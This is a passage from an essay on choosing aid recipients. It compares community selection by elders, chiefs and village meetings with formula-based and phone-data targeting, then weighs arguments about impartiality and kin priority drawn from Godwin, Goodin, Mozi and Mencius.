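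An aid organisation then suggested that people group themselves by home village, and a displaced pastor helped them form 16 groups. Each group found its headman, or elected a temporary one if he was absent, and also elected a woman. Neighbours could vouch for one another, and by the next day the representatives and officials had agreed on 1,632 names. WFP accepted the list despite some misgivings and handed out food the same day. The village representatives and officials reported no complaints about wrongful inclusion or exclusion, and they later used the method to register another 518 people.

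At Kit One, south of Juba, about 1,500 refugees had come home from Uganda. Roughly a third had returned on their own, without the registration cards that entitled others to aid. One man, who had come back before the chiefs did, had once listed residents for a UN agency distributing seeds and tools. He kept listing new arrivals after that. Residents, officials and the chiefs of the two largest ethnic groups came to trust his lists. The food had not yet arrived when Maxwell and Burns visited, so the case shows that people accepted the list but not whether food reached the people on it.

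Both methods relied on people knowing each other and on a yes-or-no question, whether someone had fled or returned. Maxwell and Burns doubt that they would work as well for a vague criterion such as vulnerability, where communities tend to share equally. The methods also depended on officials accepting the result. Elsewhere, an official refused a similar method for people who had already waited more than two months for aid, saying "I cannot work on the basis of a statement from an IDP" (internally displaced person). Someone who flees alone has no neighbours to vouch for them, so D1 and D2 could use the Jebel Kujur method only if they came from the same place or found others who did.

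### Inclusion through local groups and formal systems

Local institutions can include outsiders. Families in Akobo took in strangers from other ethnic groups, and former neighbours put up new arrivals in Mogadishu. But hospitality often does not extend beyond the clan. Belet Hawa took in more than 400 displaced households, mostly from its dominant clan, the Marehan. The district commissioner told the Somali Cash Consortium's researchers that he did not want many non-Marehan people to settle there and eventually outnumber the locals.

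Organisations run by minorities can find people whom elders leave out. In 2022 one of them, MRDO, spent three to four weeks, unpaid, listing 1,435 households displaced by drought after WFP agreed to include the neediest in later rounds. In Puntland, another organisation, PMWDO, persuaded the regional authorities to overturn a mayor's list and let it help choose the recipients. It also runs a free helpline that takes complaints about any agency and costs about $500 a month in calls. Such groups don't represent everyone either. Only 6% of men and 2% of women in the focus groups said they would prefer to complain through a minority organisation.

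Agencies can instead choose recipients themselves. The Somali Cash Consortium switched from community-based targeting to selection by individual vulnerability in 2022, according to its *Review Paper on Targeting Shift in Humanitarian Cash Assistance* (2024). Alliance2015, a network of aid organisations, reports that the consortium now names minority clans among its priority groups. Its staff still have to find households from those clans. Most of the Swiss-funded teams could name minority settlements but not minority families, because they were reluctant to ask about clan. When Thomas and Eno's partners did ask, only 3% of people declined to answer.

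Formal systems can exclude people too. When the focus groups discussed why people did not know how to complain, 18% of men cited the lack of a phone and 13% said that the information was not in their language. The returnees at Kit One lacked cards. According to an expert cited by EUAA, people returning from Western countries need identity papers, and security clearance from either the local authority or a guarantor, before they can join a camp in Mogadishu. A neighbour might at least know of a household missing from an agency's database.

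### The elders' rule

Suppose the agency with 150 units of food asks the elders of lineages A and B to divide it. They choose equal shares for their own eight households, 18.75 units each, and give D1 and D2 nothing. Each household needs 60.

| Household | Units after the elders' split | Units if each lineage then pools its food |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 28.75 | 87.1 |
| A2 to A6 | 98.75 each | 87.1 each |
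| B1 | 28.75 | 58.75 |
| B2 | 88.75 | 58.75 |
| D1 and D2 | 10 each | 10 each |

Four households fall short with or without pooling. Without it they are A1, B1, D1 and D2, and with it they are B1, B2, D1 and D2. The agency's lottery left one household short on average. Pooling makes the shortage less severe, because B1 and B2 then lack only 1.25 units each, but D1 and D2 still lack 50. Lineage A ends up with 162.5 units more than it needs, which is more than the agency delivered.

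Adding D1 and D2 to the list would not solve the problem, even though the elders could then truthfully say that they had left nobody out. An equal split among all ten households gives each 15 units, so D1 and D2 would have 25 each, less than half of what they need.

A vote might not help either. Suppose all ten households choose between the elders' original split and the lottery, and each votes for whichever gives it more aid on average. A2 to A6 and B2 each get 18.75 units from the elders' split and nothing from the lottery, so they vote for the split. The four destitute households would average 37.5 units each from the lottery, so they vote for it and lose six to four. A1 is one of those four, and although it belongs to the largest lineage, its relatives all vote for the elders' split.

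## Community selection compared with statistical selection

In the invented case, the elders gave most of the aid to households that already had enough. Economists have compared the households that real communities select with those a formula selects, and checked both against household surveys. The formula usually found slightly more of the poor, but both methods often missed about half of them.

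### Neighbours ranking neighbours in Indonesia

Indonesia had good reason to test how it selected households for aid. The World Bank estimated that a national cash programme had missed 47% of the poor in 2005–06, and anger about the lists of recipients later led more than 2,000 village officials to refuse to take part. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment run with the government's statistics office in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

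The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods. In 209 neighbourhoods, government staff collected 49 facts about every household, and a proxy means test turned these into a ranking. In 214, residents ranked one another at a meeting. The other 217 combined the two methods.

At each meeting, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall and labelled one end "poorest" and the other "most well-off". He showed residents two cards, each naming a household, and asked which household was better off. He then added the other cards one at a time until every household in the neighbourhood was ranked along the string. The government set a quota for each neighbourhood and paid that many households, starting with the poorest.

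A survey firm had already measured consumption in 5,756 households. The researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. Their error rate combines exclusion and inclusion errors.

| Households | Errors with the formula | Errors with the community meeting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 33% |
| Very poor | 48% | 47% |
| Near poor | 55% | 60% |
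| Middle income | 23% | 30% |
| Rich | 13% | 16% |

Chance could easily explain most of these gaps, except the middle-income gap and, less clearly, the overall one. Most of the extra errors in the community meetings involved households near the poverty line, so they made little difference to poverty. In a simulation of a programme paying $10 a month, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5%, and community ranking cut it to 32.0%.

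The fixed quotas reduced the formula's lead, which would have been about six percentage points without them. The formula's scores are comparable between places, so they can be used to direct more money to poorer neighbourhoods, whereas a community ranking shows only who is poor compared with their neighbours.

Residents complained much less about the lists they had made themselves. Anonymous comment boxes that the researchers left in each neighbourhood collected an average of 1.7 complaints where the formula had chosen recipients and 0.6 where the community had. About 94% of neighbourhood heads considered the community method appropriate, against 57% for the formula. The gap was smaller among ordinary residents, whose average satisfaction on a four-point scale was about 3.3 with the community method and 3.0 with the formula. Community ranking was also cheaper, at $110 per village including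 the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula.

People were just as satisfied when only a few local leaders attended the meeting. This suggests they cared more about the list itself, or about knowing that somebody local had made it, than about taking part. The stakes were also low, and a family that loses $3 may forgive its neighbours more easily than one that loses its food for the winter.

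Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned villages in Niger's national cash programme to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula meant to find people short of food. The proxy means test was best at finding households with low consumption, but the methods did about equally well by other measures of need. Local people accepted all three methods but slightly preferred the formulas to community selection. An agency therefore can't assume that residents will consider a list fairer because their neighbours drew it up.

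### Leaders and their relatives

The usual objection to community selection is elite capture, in which leaders steer aid to themselves and their families. To test for it, Alatas and colleagues opened half of the Indonesian meetings to everyone and limited the other half to at most seven people invited by the neighbourhood head. Error rates were about the same in both kinds of meeting. Compared with the formula, community ranking reduced the chance that leaders and their relatives would get onto the list by about 7 percentage points relative to other households.

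Leaders may have seen little point in cheating for $3. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested a programme worth much more, $67 to $250 a year for six years. The researchers randomly assigned 400 villages to the government's usual formula-based procedure or to a community meeting, and again varied who attended. They found no elite capture under any of these arrangements. In the villages with meetings, the families of formal leaders, such as village heads, were about 4 percentage points less likely to receive the money than other families with the same consumption.

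Formal leaders' families did capture some of the benefits of older programmes in the same villages. At a given level of consumption, they were 5 percentage points more likely than other families to have received temporary cash aid, 8 points more likely to have free health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. The families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive any of these. The new programme reached only about 12% of households, and the researchers suggest that a village head's cousin can pass as middle-income but not as one of the poorest in the village.

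The working-paper version, *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), adds that formal leaders captured benefits when officials handed them out, but not when the lists of recipients were being drawn up. If that holds elsewhere, replacing a village meeting with software would not remove the main opportunity for capture.

The study also estimates how much capture costs. Formal leaders' families made up about 15% of the population and were 9% richer than other people. In the worst case, health insurance, they had an 8-point advantage in a programme that reached 42% of households. Capture therefore raised the average consumption of recipients by about

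0.15 × (0.08 ÷ 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003,

or three tenths of one per cent. Collecting better data for the formula would have improved welfare more than 20 times as much as ending capture. The result depends on village leaders being only slightly richer than their neighbours. It would not apply to a camp owner in Mogadishu who takes half of what the residents receive.

### Chiefs and drought aid in Malawi

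The study of community selection in conditions closest to an emergency comes from southern Malawi. After a drought and a currency devaluation in 2012, the government gave food worth about $72 to selected households and left the choice mostly to village chiefs. Chiefs inherit the position, and hardly anyone checks their lists. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) followed 1,559 households in 61 villages and measured need by each household's spending per person on food other than staples.

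The researchers calculated whom a proxy means test would have chosen and compared that list with the chiefs'. The study was not a randomised trial and no village used the formula, so they could not ask whether villagers would have preferred it. They also left out people with bank accounts, who tend to be richer, so they may have missed some of the chiefs' errors.

Counting both kinds of error, as in Indonesia, the chiefs misclassified about 36% of households and the formula about 30%. A lottery would have misclassified about 38%, a difference from the chiefs that could be due to chance. But the chiefs avoided the worst mistakes much better than a lottery would, because most of the households they misclassified were close to the cut-off.

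The formula outperformed the chiefs partly because of how the researchers built it. They fitted its weights to the same households that it then ranked, which no government could do without first measuring everyone's spending. When they took the weights from a national survey instead, the error rate rose to about 34%, too close to the chiefs' rate for the researchers to distinguish the two.

Chiefs also knew about recent events. Families that had suffered a drought or flood in the previous three months were 8 percentage points more likely to get food than similar families that had not. Under the formula, the difference would have been only about 3 points, which may be due to chance. A family's roof and schooling reveal little about whether its crop failed last month, and food spending in this sample changed a lot from one survey to the next.

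The chiefs favoured their relatives, who were 12 percentage points more likely to receive food aid than comparable villagers. Basurto and colleagues conclude that this did little harm overall, since the relatives were about as poor as everyone else. The average recipient was therefore just as poor, but a family unrelated to the chief still had a worse chance of getting food than an equally hungry family that was related, which is discrimination by Pictet's standard.

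### Ranking people by their phone records

Togo had no register of poor households when Covid-19 arrived, and its last census was from 2011. For the rural expansion of the Novissi cash programme, the government used a method that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, developed and evaluated. It works in several steps:

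1. Satellite images give an estimate of wealth for every square of land 2.4 km across, and the government uses these to pick the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts.
2. Interviewers telephone a sample of mobile subscribers and ask the questions for a proxy means test.
3. Researchers match each answer to the phone company's records of how that person has used their phone.
4. An algorithm learns which patterns of use go with poverty.
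5. The algorithm scores every subscriber in the chosen cantons, including those nobody interviewed, and the programme pays the people with the lowest scores.

The method is a proxy means test that uses phone habits instead of assets such as housing and livestock. It scores subscribers, so families without a phone have no score, but they could not have received Novissi money anyway because people had to register and collect it by phone.

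The rural programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The evaluation published in 2022 reported that 47% of recipients were among the poorest 29% (precision) and that 47% of the poorest 29% became recipients (recall). The two are equal because the programme had as many places as there were people in the poorest 29%, so each place given to a better-off person left out one of the poorest. In a group of 1,000, the programme would have reached 136 of the 290 poorest, compared with about 85 under a lottery.

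The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method reached, in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 63% |

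Phone records did best in the countryside, where most people were poor and cruder methods could hardly distinguish between them. Nationally, giving all the money to farm workers would have done slightly better than the phone-based algorithm. The proxy means test looks strongest, but it required a national register that Togo lacked, and its 63% figure assumes newly fitted weights.

For the rural result, Aiken and colleagues also had to treat the proxy means test's estimate of consumption as the truth, because the phone survey was too short to measure consumption itself. The estimate captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 47% therefore measures how well one prediction matched another. The study didn't test community selection in Togo, so it can't show whether villagers would have done better.

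Missing 53% of the poorest people is ordinary for this kind of programme. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, in which every scheme missed at least 44% of its intended recipients.

### What researchers have learned since Togo

Phone models become outdated quickly. The Togo study found that precision fell by 10 to 14% when the model or the records were about 18 months old, which removed most of the advantage over choosing by district. An agency would have to pay for new surveys regularly, and a war or drought would probably make old surveys useless sooner.

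*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone records, a proxy means test and community rankings in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was the most accurate. Phone records cost much less per person screened, which can make them the better choice for a very large programme that pays each household a small amount.

Researchers have also found that a model's score depends heavily on the measure of poverty they test it against. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) used phone and satellite data from 2013 to rank 13,985 small areas of Sri Lanka, though not the households inside them. Its best model found 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, as measured by an index of housing and possessions. But for larger districts, the index and official estimates of consumption poverty agreed on only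 17 of the 25 poorest, so even a model that matched the index perfectly would have missed eight of the 25 districts where consumption was lowest. The model also made larger errors in areas that differed sharply from their neighbours, such as a poor settlement surrounded by richer ones.

Better statistics can still reduce errors. In *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) built models for Indonesia that take account of neighbouring districts, and cut exclusion errors from 28% to 20%. This result is not directly comparable with Togo's 53%, because the poorest 40% of a whole country are easier to find than the poorest 29% of Togo's poorest districts. They also tested the models only on households that surveyors had already interviewed, whereas a working programme also misses people whom nobody has registered.

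Improving accuracy may not be the best use of money. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) argue that planners should treat the number of people served, the size of the benefit and the quality of the data as choices to weigh against one another. Earlier theoretical work found that when a programme serves very few people, adding places usually does more good than improving the ranking.

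The Togo figures allow a rough comparison between improving the ranking and adding places. In the group of 1,000, raising precision and recall from 47% to 60% would reach 38 more poor people. Of the 710 people without a place, 154 are poor, so reaching another 38 by lottery would take about 175 extra places. Using the existing ranking to fill them would take fewer. The better ranking is worth buying if it costs less than the extra places.

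### Mistakes about poverty and other ideas of need

A community's list may differ from a list based on consumption because the community misjudged who was poor or because it was judging something other than consumption. The Indonesian data contain evidence for both explanations.

Some of the mismatch was error. The researchers had shuffled the cards, so households came up in random order. Residents ranked the first few slightly more accurately than the formula did, but the error rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the last household than for the first. The trend falls just short of statistical significance, but it fits with people tiring during meetings that lasted 1.7 hours on average. Premand and Schnitzer also found that manipulation and poor information affected community selection in Niger.

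But fatigue doesn't explain why communities' rankings differed from consumption rankings in a consistent direction. Before the experiment, the survey firm had privately asked residents to rank some of their neighbours and to place their own household on a ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's final ranking matched these opinions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

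| Yardstick | Formula | Community meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| The neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Households' views of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that meetings also came closer than the formula to people's views of their own situation. This suggests that meetings did more than reproduce what neighbours already thought of one another, including their prejudices. Holding meetings in the daytime, when more women came, did not change the results, so these views were not limited to men. Residents also did not simply lack information about consumption, because their private rankings helped to predict it even after the researchers had accounted for everything in the formula.

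Residents seem to have considered a household's capacity to earn when judging how poor it was. At the meetings, they ranked households headed by widows about 11 percentile points poorer than other households with the same consumption. In private rankings, residents also treated households as poorer if the head had little schooling or if someone was disabled or seriously ill. Alatas and colleagues suggest that communities want to help people who can't earn more, but concede that residents may just be using schooling as a visible sign of poverty.

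The evidence about family support is mixed. Meetings ranked leaders' relatives about 5 points richer than their consumption implied, perhaps because they could get help from better-off relatives in a bad year. In private, residents also ranked families with relatives living elsewhere, who could send money, as slightly better off. Yet they ranked families with more relatives in the neighbourhood as slightly poorer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were taking help from kin into account. They may have been favouring their own relatives. In the meetings, this effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

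When Malawi's chiefs distributed subsidised fertiliser, they also aimed to give relatively more of it to households that would gain the most from using it, mainly in villages where people shared a lot. This is an error when judged by a poverty survey, but the village may eat better if the best farmer gets the fertiliser and shares the extra maize than if the fertiliser goes to the poorest farmer.

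Consumption is an incomplete measure of need. A widow whose brother-in-law feeds her may consume as much as a neighbour who feeds himself, and a survey would rank them equally. Her neighbours know that her meals depend on her brother-in-law's goodwill. They could reasonably put her first, but an agency that relied on the survey would record their choice as a mistake.

### Emergencies and what happens after the handout

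Most of this evidence concerns peacetime poverty programmes, which aim to find people who are poor year after year. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray summarise a study in Niger which found that a proxy means test was better at identifying the persistently poor, while household economy analysis, a method based on how families get their food and income, was better at finding people who were temporarily short of food. In a food voucher programme in Burkina Faso, choosing by district found the vulnerable areas, but a proxy means test struggled to pick out the most vulnerable households within them.

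Schnitzer and Stoeffler compared proxy means tests with community selection across nine programmes in six countries of the Sahel. According to Gonzales Martinez and Cooray's account of the study, the tests identified poor households better, but neither method worked well where people had similarly low incomes. Kakuma and the villages of Bahr el Ghazal were such places, so a trial's three-point gap between the methods may have little relevance there.

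Few of these studies tracked what happened to the aid after people received it. Basurto and colleagues did, and found that sharing raised the proportion of households with some of the food aid from 34% to 59%. Sharing didn't make the distribution more favourable to the poor, because people mostly shared with others about as poor as themselves. Among households that shared their vouchers for fertiliser and seed, 83% said the chief had told them whether to do so. The chief's influence therefore extended well beyond the official list, as it did in South Sudan.

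An error rate describes a list, not who goes hungry after people share. In a trial with the ten households, the lottery and the rule that relied on A1's relatives would each have one exclusion error, but only the second would reliably feed everyone once each lineage pooled its food.

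## Arguments for and against deferring to local norms

An agency may have reasons to follow a chief's list even if a formula makes fewer errors. It may think the chief knows things the formula misses (deference as evidence), expect villagers to undo any other list (deference as accommodation), or believe the decision belongs to the villagers (deference as authority). Agencies tend to use phrases such as "community-based" for all three, but each reason justifies a different amount of deference and fails under different conditions.

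### Evidence, accommodation and authority

An agency that defers to neighbours as evidence treats their opinion as one measurement among others. Suppose a formula estimates that B1 holds 20 units of food and is typically wrong by 10, while the neighbours say 10 units and are typically wrong by 20. If the two sources make independent errors and neither leans consistently one way, the best estimate weights each by one over the square of its typical error:

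(20 × 1/100 + 10 × 1/400) ÷ (1/100 + 1/400) = 18.

The neighbours' opinion gets a fifth of the weight. If a flood then makes the formula's data out of date and raises its typical error to 40, the estimate becomes 12 and the neighbours' opinion gets four fifths of the weight. On this view, an agency should defer to local people only as far as they are reliable compared with its other sources.

Evidence of this kind is weak when the informants gain from the answer, or when they have never met the household, as may be true of D1 and D2. If all the elders share a prejudice, consulting more of them doesn't help. Neighbours can be right or wrong about need only if everyone agrees what need is. Indonesian villagers ranked widows as poorer than the widows' consumption implied, perhaps because the villagers cared about who could earn. An agency that follows them on that point is deferring to their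 values, and it can't decide whether to do so by measuring need more accurately.

The argument for accommodating local norms starts from what people will do after the distribution. Suppose the agency wants to give 50 units each to households B1, D1 and D2, and the elders demand 50 of those units for the lineages to divide as they like. If the agency agrees, it can feed two of the three households. If it refuses, it feeds all three unless the elders undo the distribution, in which case it feeds none. If the probability that they undo it is *q*, refusing feeds 3 × (1 − *q*) households on average, so agreeing feeds more households on average only when *q* is above one third.

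An agency can accommodate a sharing norm it thinks is wrong, but it then has a reason to concede as little as possible. It has no reason to concede anything if it can deliver aid in a form that people don't redistribute. South Sudanese mothers, for example, mostly did not share their packets of therapeutic paste.

Accommodation rewards whoever can cause the most disruption. In the Somaliland dispute over 500 cash grants, people warned of violence, and the compromise left 400 of the grants with households on the original list. D1 and D2 can't threaten anybody. Each concession may also raise *q* next time, because the elders learn that threats work.

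An agency defers to authority when it accepts a decision because someone else has the right to make it, even though the agency believes the decision is mistaken. A doctor does this when a competent patient refuses an operation. This kind of deference goes furthest because it still applies when the formula improves or the elders lose the power to interfere. DuBois and Healy meant this kind when they defended people's right to make mistakes in their own affairs. The argument for it fails if the people deciding have no right to decide for everyone affected, and the dispute is often about whether they have that right.

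### Whose aid it is

The argument from authority usually depends on ownership:

1. Aid given to a community belongs to that community.
2. People may divide what belongs to them by their own norms.
3. So whoever distributes the aid should follow the community's norms.

The claim that the aid belongs to the community is sometimes true. When Leysan families fled to Baidoa, their own clan fed them for two months, and the clan could give that food to whomever it chose. But relief food usually comes from donors who give an agency money to help people in need, often based on a count that includes people like D1 and D2. The agency is then something like a trustee. It controls the food but has to use it for the benefit of people in need. On this reading, the food belongs to neither the agency nor the elders.

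The idea of a trust can justify too much. In *Political Justice*, first published in 1793, the English philosopher Godwin held that all property is a trust. In his view, if my neighbour needs ten pounds that I can spare, and nobody could use the money better, he has as complete a right to it as if I had signed a bond. By that standard, A2 would hold its own 20 spare units in trust for the neediest stranger, and the right to feed one's relatives first would disappear. The reply about aid needs only the much weaker claim that people who accept food for a purpose should use it for that purpose.

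A defender of the community can object that nobody in the village appointed the agency as trustee. That is a fair complaint about how agencies get their power, but it doesn't make the food the elders' property. A more serious problem for the trust argument is that a trustee is bound only to the donor's purpose. If a donor had given the food for lineage A alone, the trustee would owe it to lineage A. The argument therefore supports impartiality only where the donor meant the aid for everyone in need.

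Villagers in Bahr el Ghazal saw relief food as a free resource for all. That local view supports an equal ration, not a list of recipients made up of the chief's relatives.

Suppose the community jointly owns the aid. If D1 and D2 are among the owners, the elders' equal split between the two lineages gave away D1 and D2's share. A six-to-four vote doesn't justify that, just as six heirs can't vote the other four out of an inheritance. Anyone who says D1 and D2 aren't owners has to explain why living in the place and going hungry there doesn't make a household part of the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) calls this the Inclusion Problem, in which members of a group can be perfectly fair to one another while drawing the group's boundary arbitrarily.

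Even if people may divide their goods as they like, it follows only that others shouldn't stop them, not that others must do the dividing for them. An agency can respect this right by not interfering when recipients share their rations. If it writes kin priority into its own software, it takes part in the exclusion and shares responsibility for it.

An agency that defers to local norms may follow a norm that the community doesn't hold. In South Sudan, the duty to feed relatives covers a man's own grain but not public goods, so an agency that learned of the duty but not its limit would wrongly apply it to pooled aid.

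The case for local authority is stronger when it doesn't rest on ownership. People who have to live with a decision should have a say in it, and the camp's residents didn't elect the agency and can't dismiss it. This is a good reason to give residents real power over how the agency ranks them. But it applies to every resident, including D1 and D2. It gives the elders a right to decide only if they answer to everyone they decide for.

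### A distributor has no relatives

The argument from role leads in the opposite direction:

1. A person may favour someone as kin only because the two are related.
2. A distributor, as a distributor, is not related to the people it ranks.
3. So a distributor may not favour any of them as kin.

Philosophers disagree about why favouring one's family is permissible, but the main accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy all fit the first premise. Some philosophers argue that people need room for the personal commitments that give their lives meaning. Others hold that relationships are valuable in themselves and create duties between the people in them. Simon Keller thinks the reasons come from facts about the loved person, and that the relationship is a background condition that makes those facts count for a particular agent. Whichever account is right, A2's bond with A1 gives A2,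 but not the agency, a reason to feed A1 first.

*Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes a conflict that people often face when deciding who gets aid. A has to allocate scarce resources between B, who has a special relationship with A, and C, who is needier. A's relationship with B is a reason to favour B, even though equality favours C. If A is software, it has no such relationship and doesn't face this conflict.

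A human distributor may well have a cousin in the queue. The encyclopedia gives the example of a professor on a hiring committee, who may care for her own children before other people's but must still judge job candidates on merit. Similarly, an aid worker may put family first in private life but must distribute aid impartially.

Godwin would have rejected the first premise, because he thought nobody may favour kin. In his best-known example, the palace of Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, is on fire, and a rescuer can save either Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, whose books would improve thousands of lives, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that should overturn impartial truth. In a later edition, the servant is a valet who might be the rescuer's brother or father.

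Few people have accepted Godwin's answer. Goodin (1988) notes in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that writers now tell the story more often to discredit impartiality than to defend it. But the rescuer in the story happens to be a son. If he were instead a dispatcher with one fire engine and two burning houses, Godwin's question would sound reasonable. A dispatcher who sends the engine to his mother's house because she is his mother abuses his position. The argument from role explains why the same preference seems right in the son and wrong in the dispatcher.

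Godwin's example also shows that a rule can ignore kinship and still not allocate aid by need. He ranked people by their value to society, so he would save the archbishop before the chambermaid however badly she was burned. The Seattle dialysis committees ran into trouble for making a similar judgement. Godwin later softened his position. According to Thomas's *William Godwin*, he listed his "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the errors of *Political Justice*.

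The philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. As Callcut explains, Fried suggested that the man may save her because chance decided who was on deck, which is no more unfair than a lottery. The stranger's husband or wife could just as easily have been there. Bernard Williams objected that her being his wife should be reason enough, and that a man who needs a moral principle to tell him he may save her has "one thought too many".

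Williams's point that a husband should act directly out of love for his wife, not from a principle, is persuasive, but it doesn't help a planner that has to divide 150 units of aid among strangers. The planner has no love for them to act on, so it has to work from principles.

Fried's argument could support using kinship as a tiebreaker among equally destitute households, but only if chance determines who holds the power to rescue. In a camp where most registrars come from the strongest clan, the same families would win every tie, whereas a lottery would give everyone the same chance.

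### Mohists and Confucians

Chinese philosophers argued about whether care should be equal or graded more than two thousand years before Godwin. Mozi, teaching in the fifth century BCE, blamed war and theft on people who cared for their own family or state but not for others. He called for impartial care, *jian ai*. His followers did not want to abolish duties to parents. They argued that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that he brings this about by treating their parents well.

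The *Mozi*, the book of his school, supports this with a story about a man leaving for a war or a distant mission from which he may not return. He must entrust his parents, wife and children either to a friend who cares for others as he does for his own, or to one who looks after only his own. According to the text, even people who mock impartial care would choose the impartial friend.

This argument is weak as a guide to how people should treat their own families, because a man can want an impartial guardian for his children and still love them more than anyone else's. It is much stronger when applied to distributors, because a household that depends on an aid list is in the position of the family left behind. D1, who has no friend on the committee, should want the committee to be impartial. A1 should want this too, because A1 can't be sure that the next committee will come from lineage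 A.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, said that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. He asked whether the Mohist Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves a neighbour's baby as much as his own brother's child. Confucians hold that people first learn to care within the family, then extend that care to others in weaker degrees.

Mencius nevertheless gave rulers advice that suits D1 and D2 well. He told a king that King Wen's good government had put four groups first because they had nobody to turn to: old men without wives, old women without husbands, old people without children, and children without fathers. Under this arrangement, families follow graded care, while the ruler starts by helping people who have no family to look after them.

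Mencius was less consistent about rulers' own relatives. Asked what the sage emperor Shun would do if his father committed murder, Mencius answered that Shun would let the judge arrest him, then give up the throne and flee with him to the coast. Shun would stay loyal to his father without using his office to protect him. Yet Mencius also defended Shun for granting land to his wicked brother, arguing that an emperor could not leave his brother a commoner. In the text, officials governed the land so that the brother couldn't mistreat the people there. A modern reader may think this concedes the objection.

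### Rules that allow people to favour their own

The argument from role shows that a distributor may not favour people according to its own preferences, but not that the rule it applies must ignore kinship. An executor, usually unrelated to the heirs, properly gives a dead man's savings to his children because the will names them. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker distinguishes applying a rule impartially from assessing the rule impartially. An executor can apply a partial rule impartially, and so can a computer. If A2 asked the agency's software to send A2's own 20 spare units to the nearest hungry relative, the software could do so without wronging anyone.

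Whether a rule for the agency's 150 units could favour kin depends on how the rule might be justified. According to Sládeček (2016), in *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere*, the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished two levels of impartiality. First-order impartiality means giving no special weight to one's own family and friends in everyday conduct. Second-order impartiality means that a society's rules and institutions must be acceptable to everyone who lives under them. Barry required only the second. Everybody wants to be free to raise their own children and choose their own friends, and can accept the same freedom for others, so impartial rules leave people considerable room to be partial.

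The best available defence of kinship sharing is that D1 would also want A2's freedom to feed A1 first if D1 had a nephew nearby. But Barry thought even ordinary morality requires first-order impartiality of "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities", and somebody who manages an aid list is close to a bureaucrat. Sládeček makes the same point about a parent judging a competition her child has entered.

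Sládeček also considers the exclusive Caledonian Club and finds its partiality morally acceptable. People turned away from a club can join another or found their own, but a lineage that controls the only food in the district leaves those it excludes with no other source. The lineage is more like another of his examples, an institution that makes some citizens second class because of their ethnicity, which those citizens have good reason to reject.

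Some partiality by officials may still be forgivable. Sládeček discusses the case of Heinz, a man who breaks the law to get a drug for his dying wife, and argues that the public can recognise his devotion as a mitigating circumstance. People could likewise be lenient with a registrar who slips her starving sister onto the list, without changing the rule for every registrar. South Sudanese interviewees who forgave the desperate more readily than the powerful seem to have judged this way.

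Goodin offers a different justification for special duties, which he thinks are "distributed general duties". Everybody has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of bathers rush in they get in one another's way, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides the day equally among all patients, even though some doctors are better than others. Goodin was writing about why states put their own citizens first, but the reasoning extends easily to families. Relatives know who is hungry and are close at hand, so a society that wants everyone fed may sensibly tell people to feed their own kin first.

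Godwin conceded that, as long as help for the poor was haphazard, it might be right to provide for one's family before strangers, so "that each man may have his claim and resource". He added that this argument held only in ordinary cases and that more urgent need took priority.

Goodin's account limits kin priority in a way its defenders may not like. If the point of assigning responsibility is to cover everybody, partiality is justified only as long as everybody has a protector. Someone who was never assigned one, or whose protector is unwilling or unable to help, becomes the "residual responsibility" of everyone else. Goodin compares such a person to a patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor, and who is then the concern of every doctor in the hospital. He also thinks it wrong for states to press their own citizens' claims strongly against people who have no advocate.

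Among the ten households, D1 and D2 have no protector and B1's only relative can't cover its shortfall, so Goodin's account leads to the same allocation as the rule that relied on lineage A. Under his account, families may favour their own, so the distributor should put people with well-supplied relatives last. In Mencius, King Wen set similar priorities.

Goodin acknowledges a weakness in this account. Once a duty is somebody's job, others may stop checking that it gets done. Bystanders may leave a swimmer to a lifeguard who is botching the rescue, and an agency that has assigned responsibility for A1 to A1's relatives may stop checking whether A1 eats. People who share food with their kin may also find the theory odd. A Dinka man who lends his brother a cow doesn't think he is carrying out the local part of a universal scheme, and Williams would say that he shouldn't think of it that way.

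### Minorities within minorities

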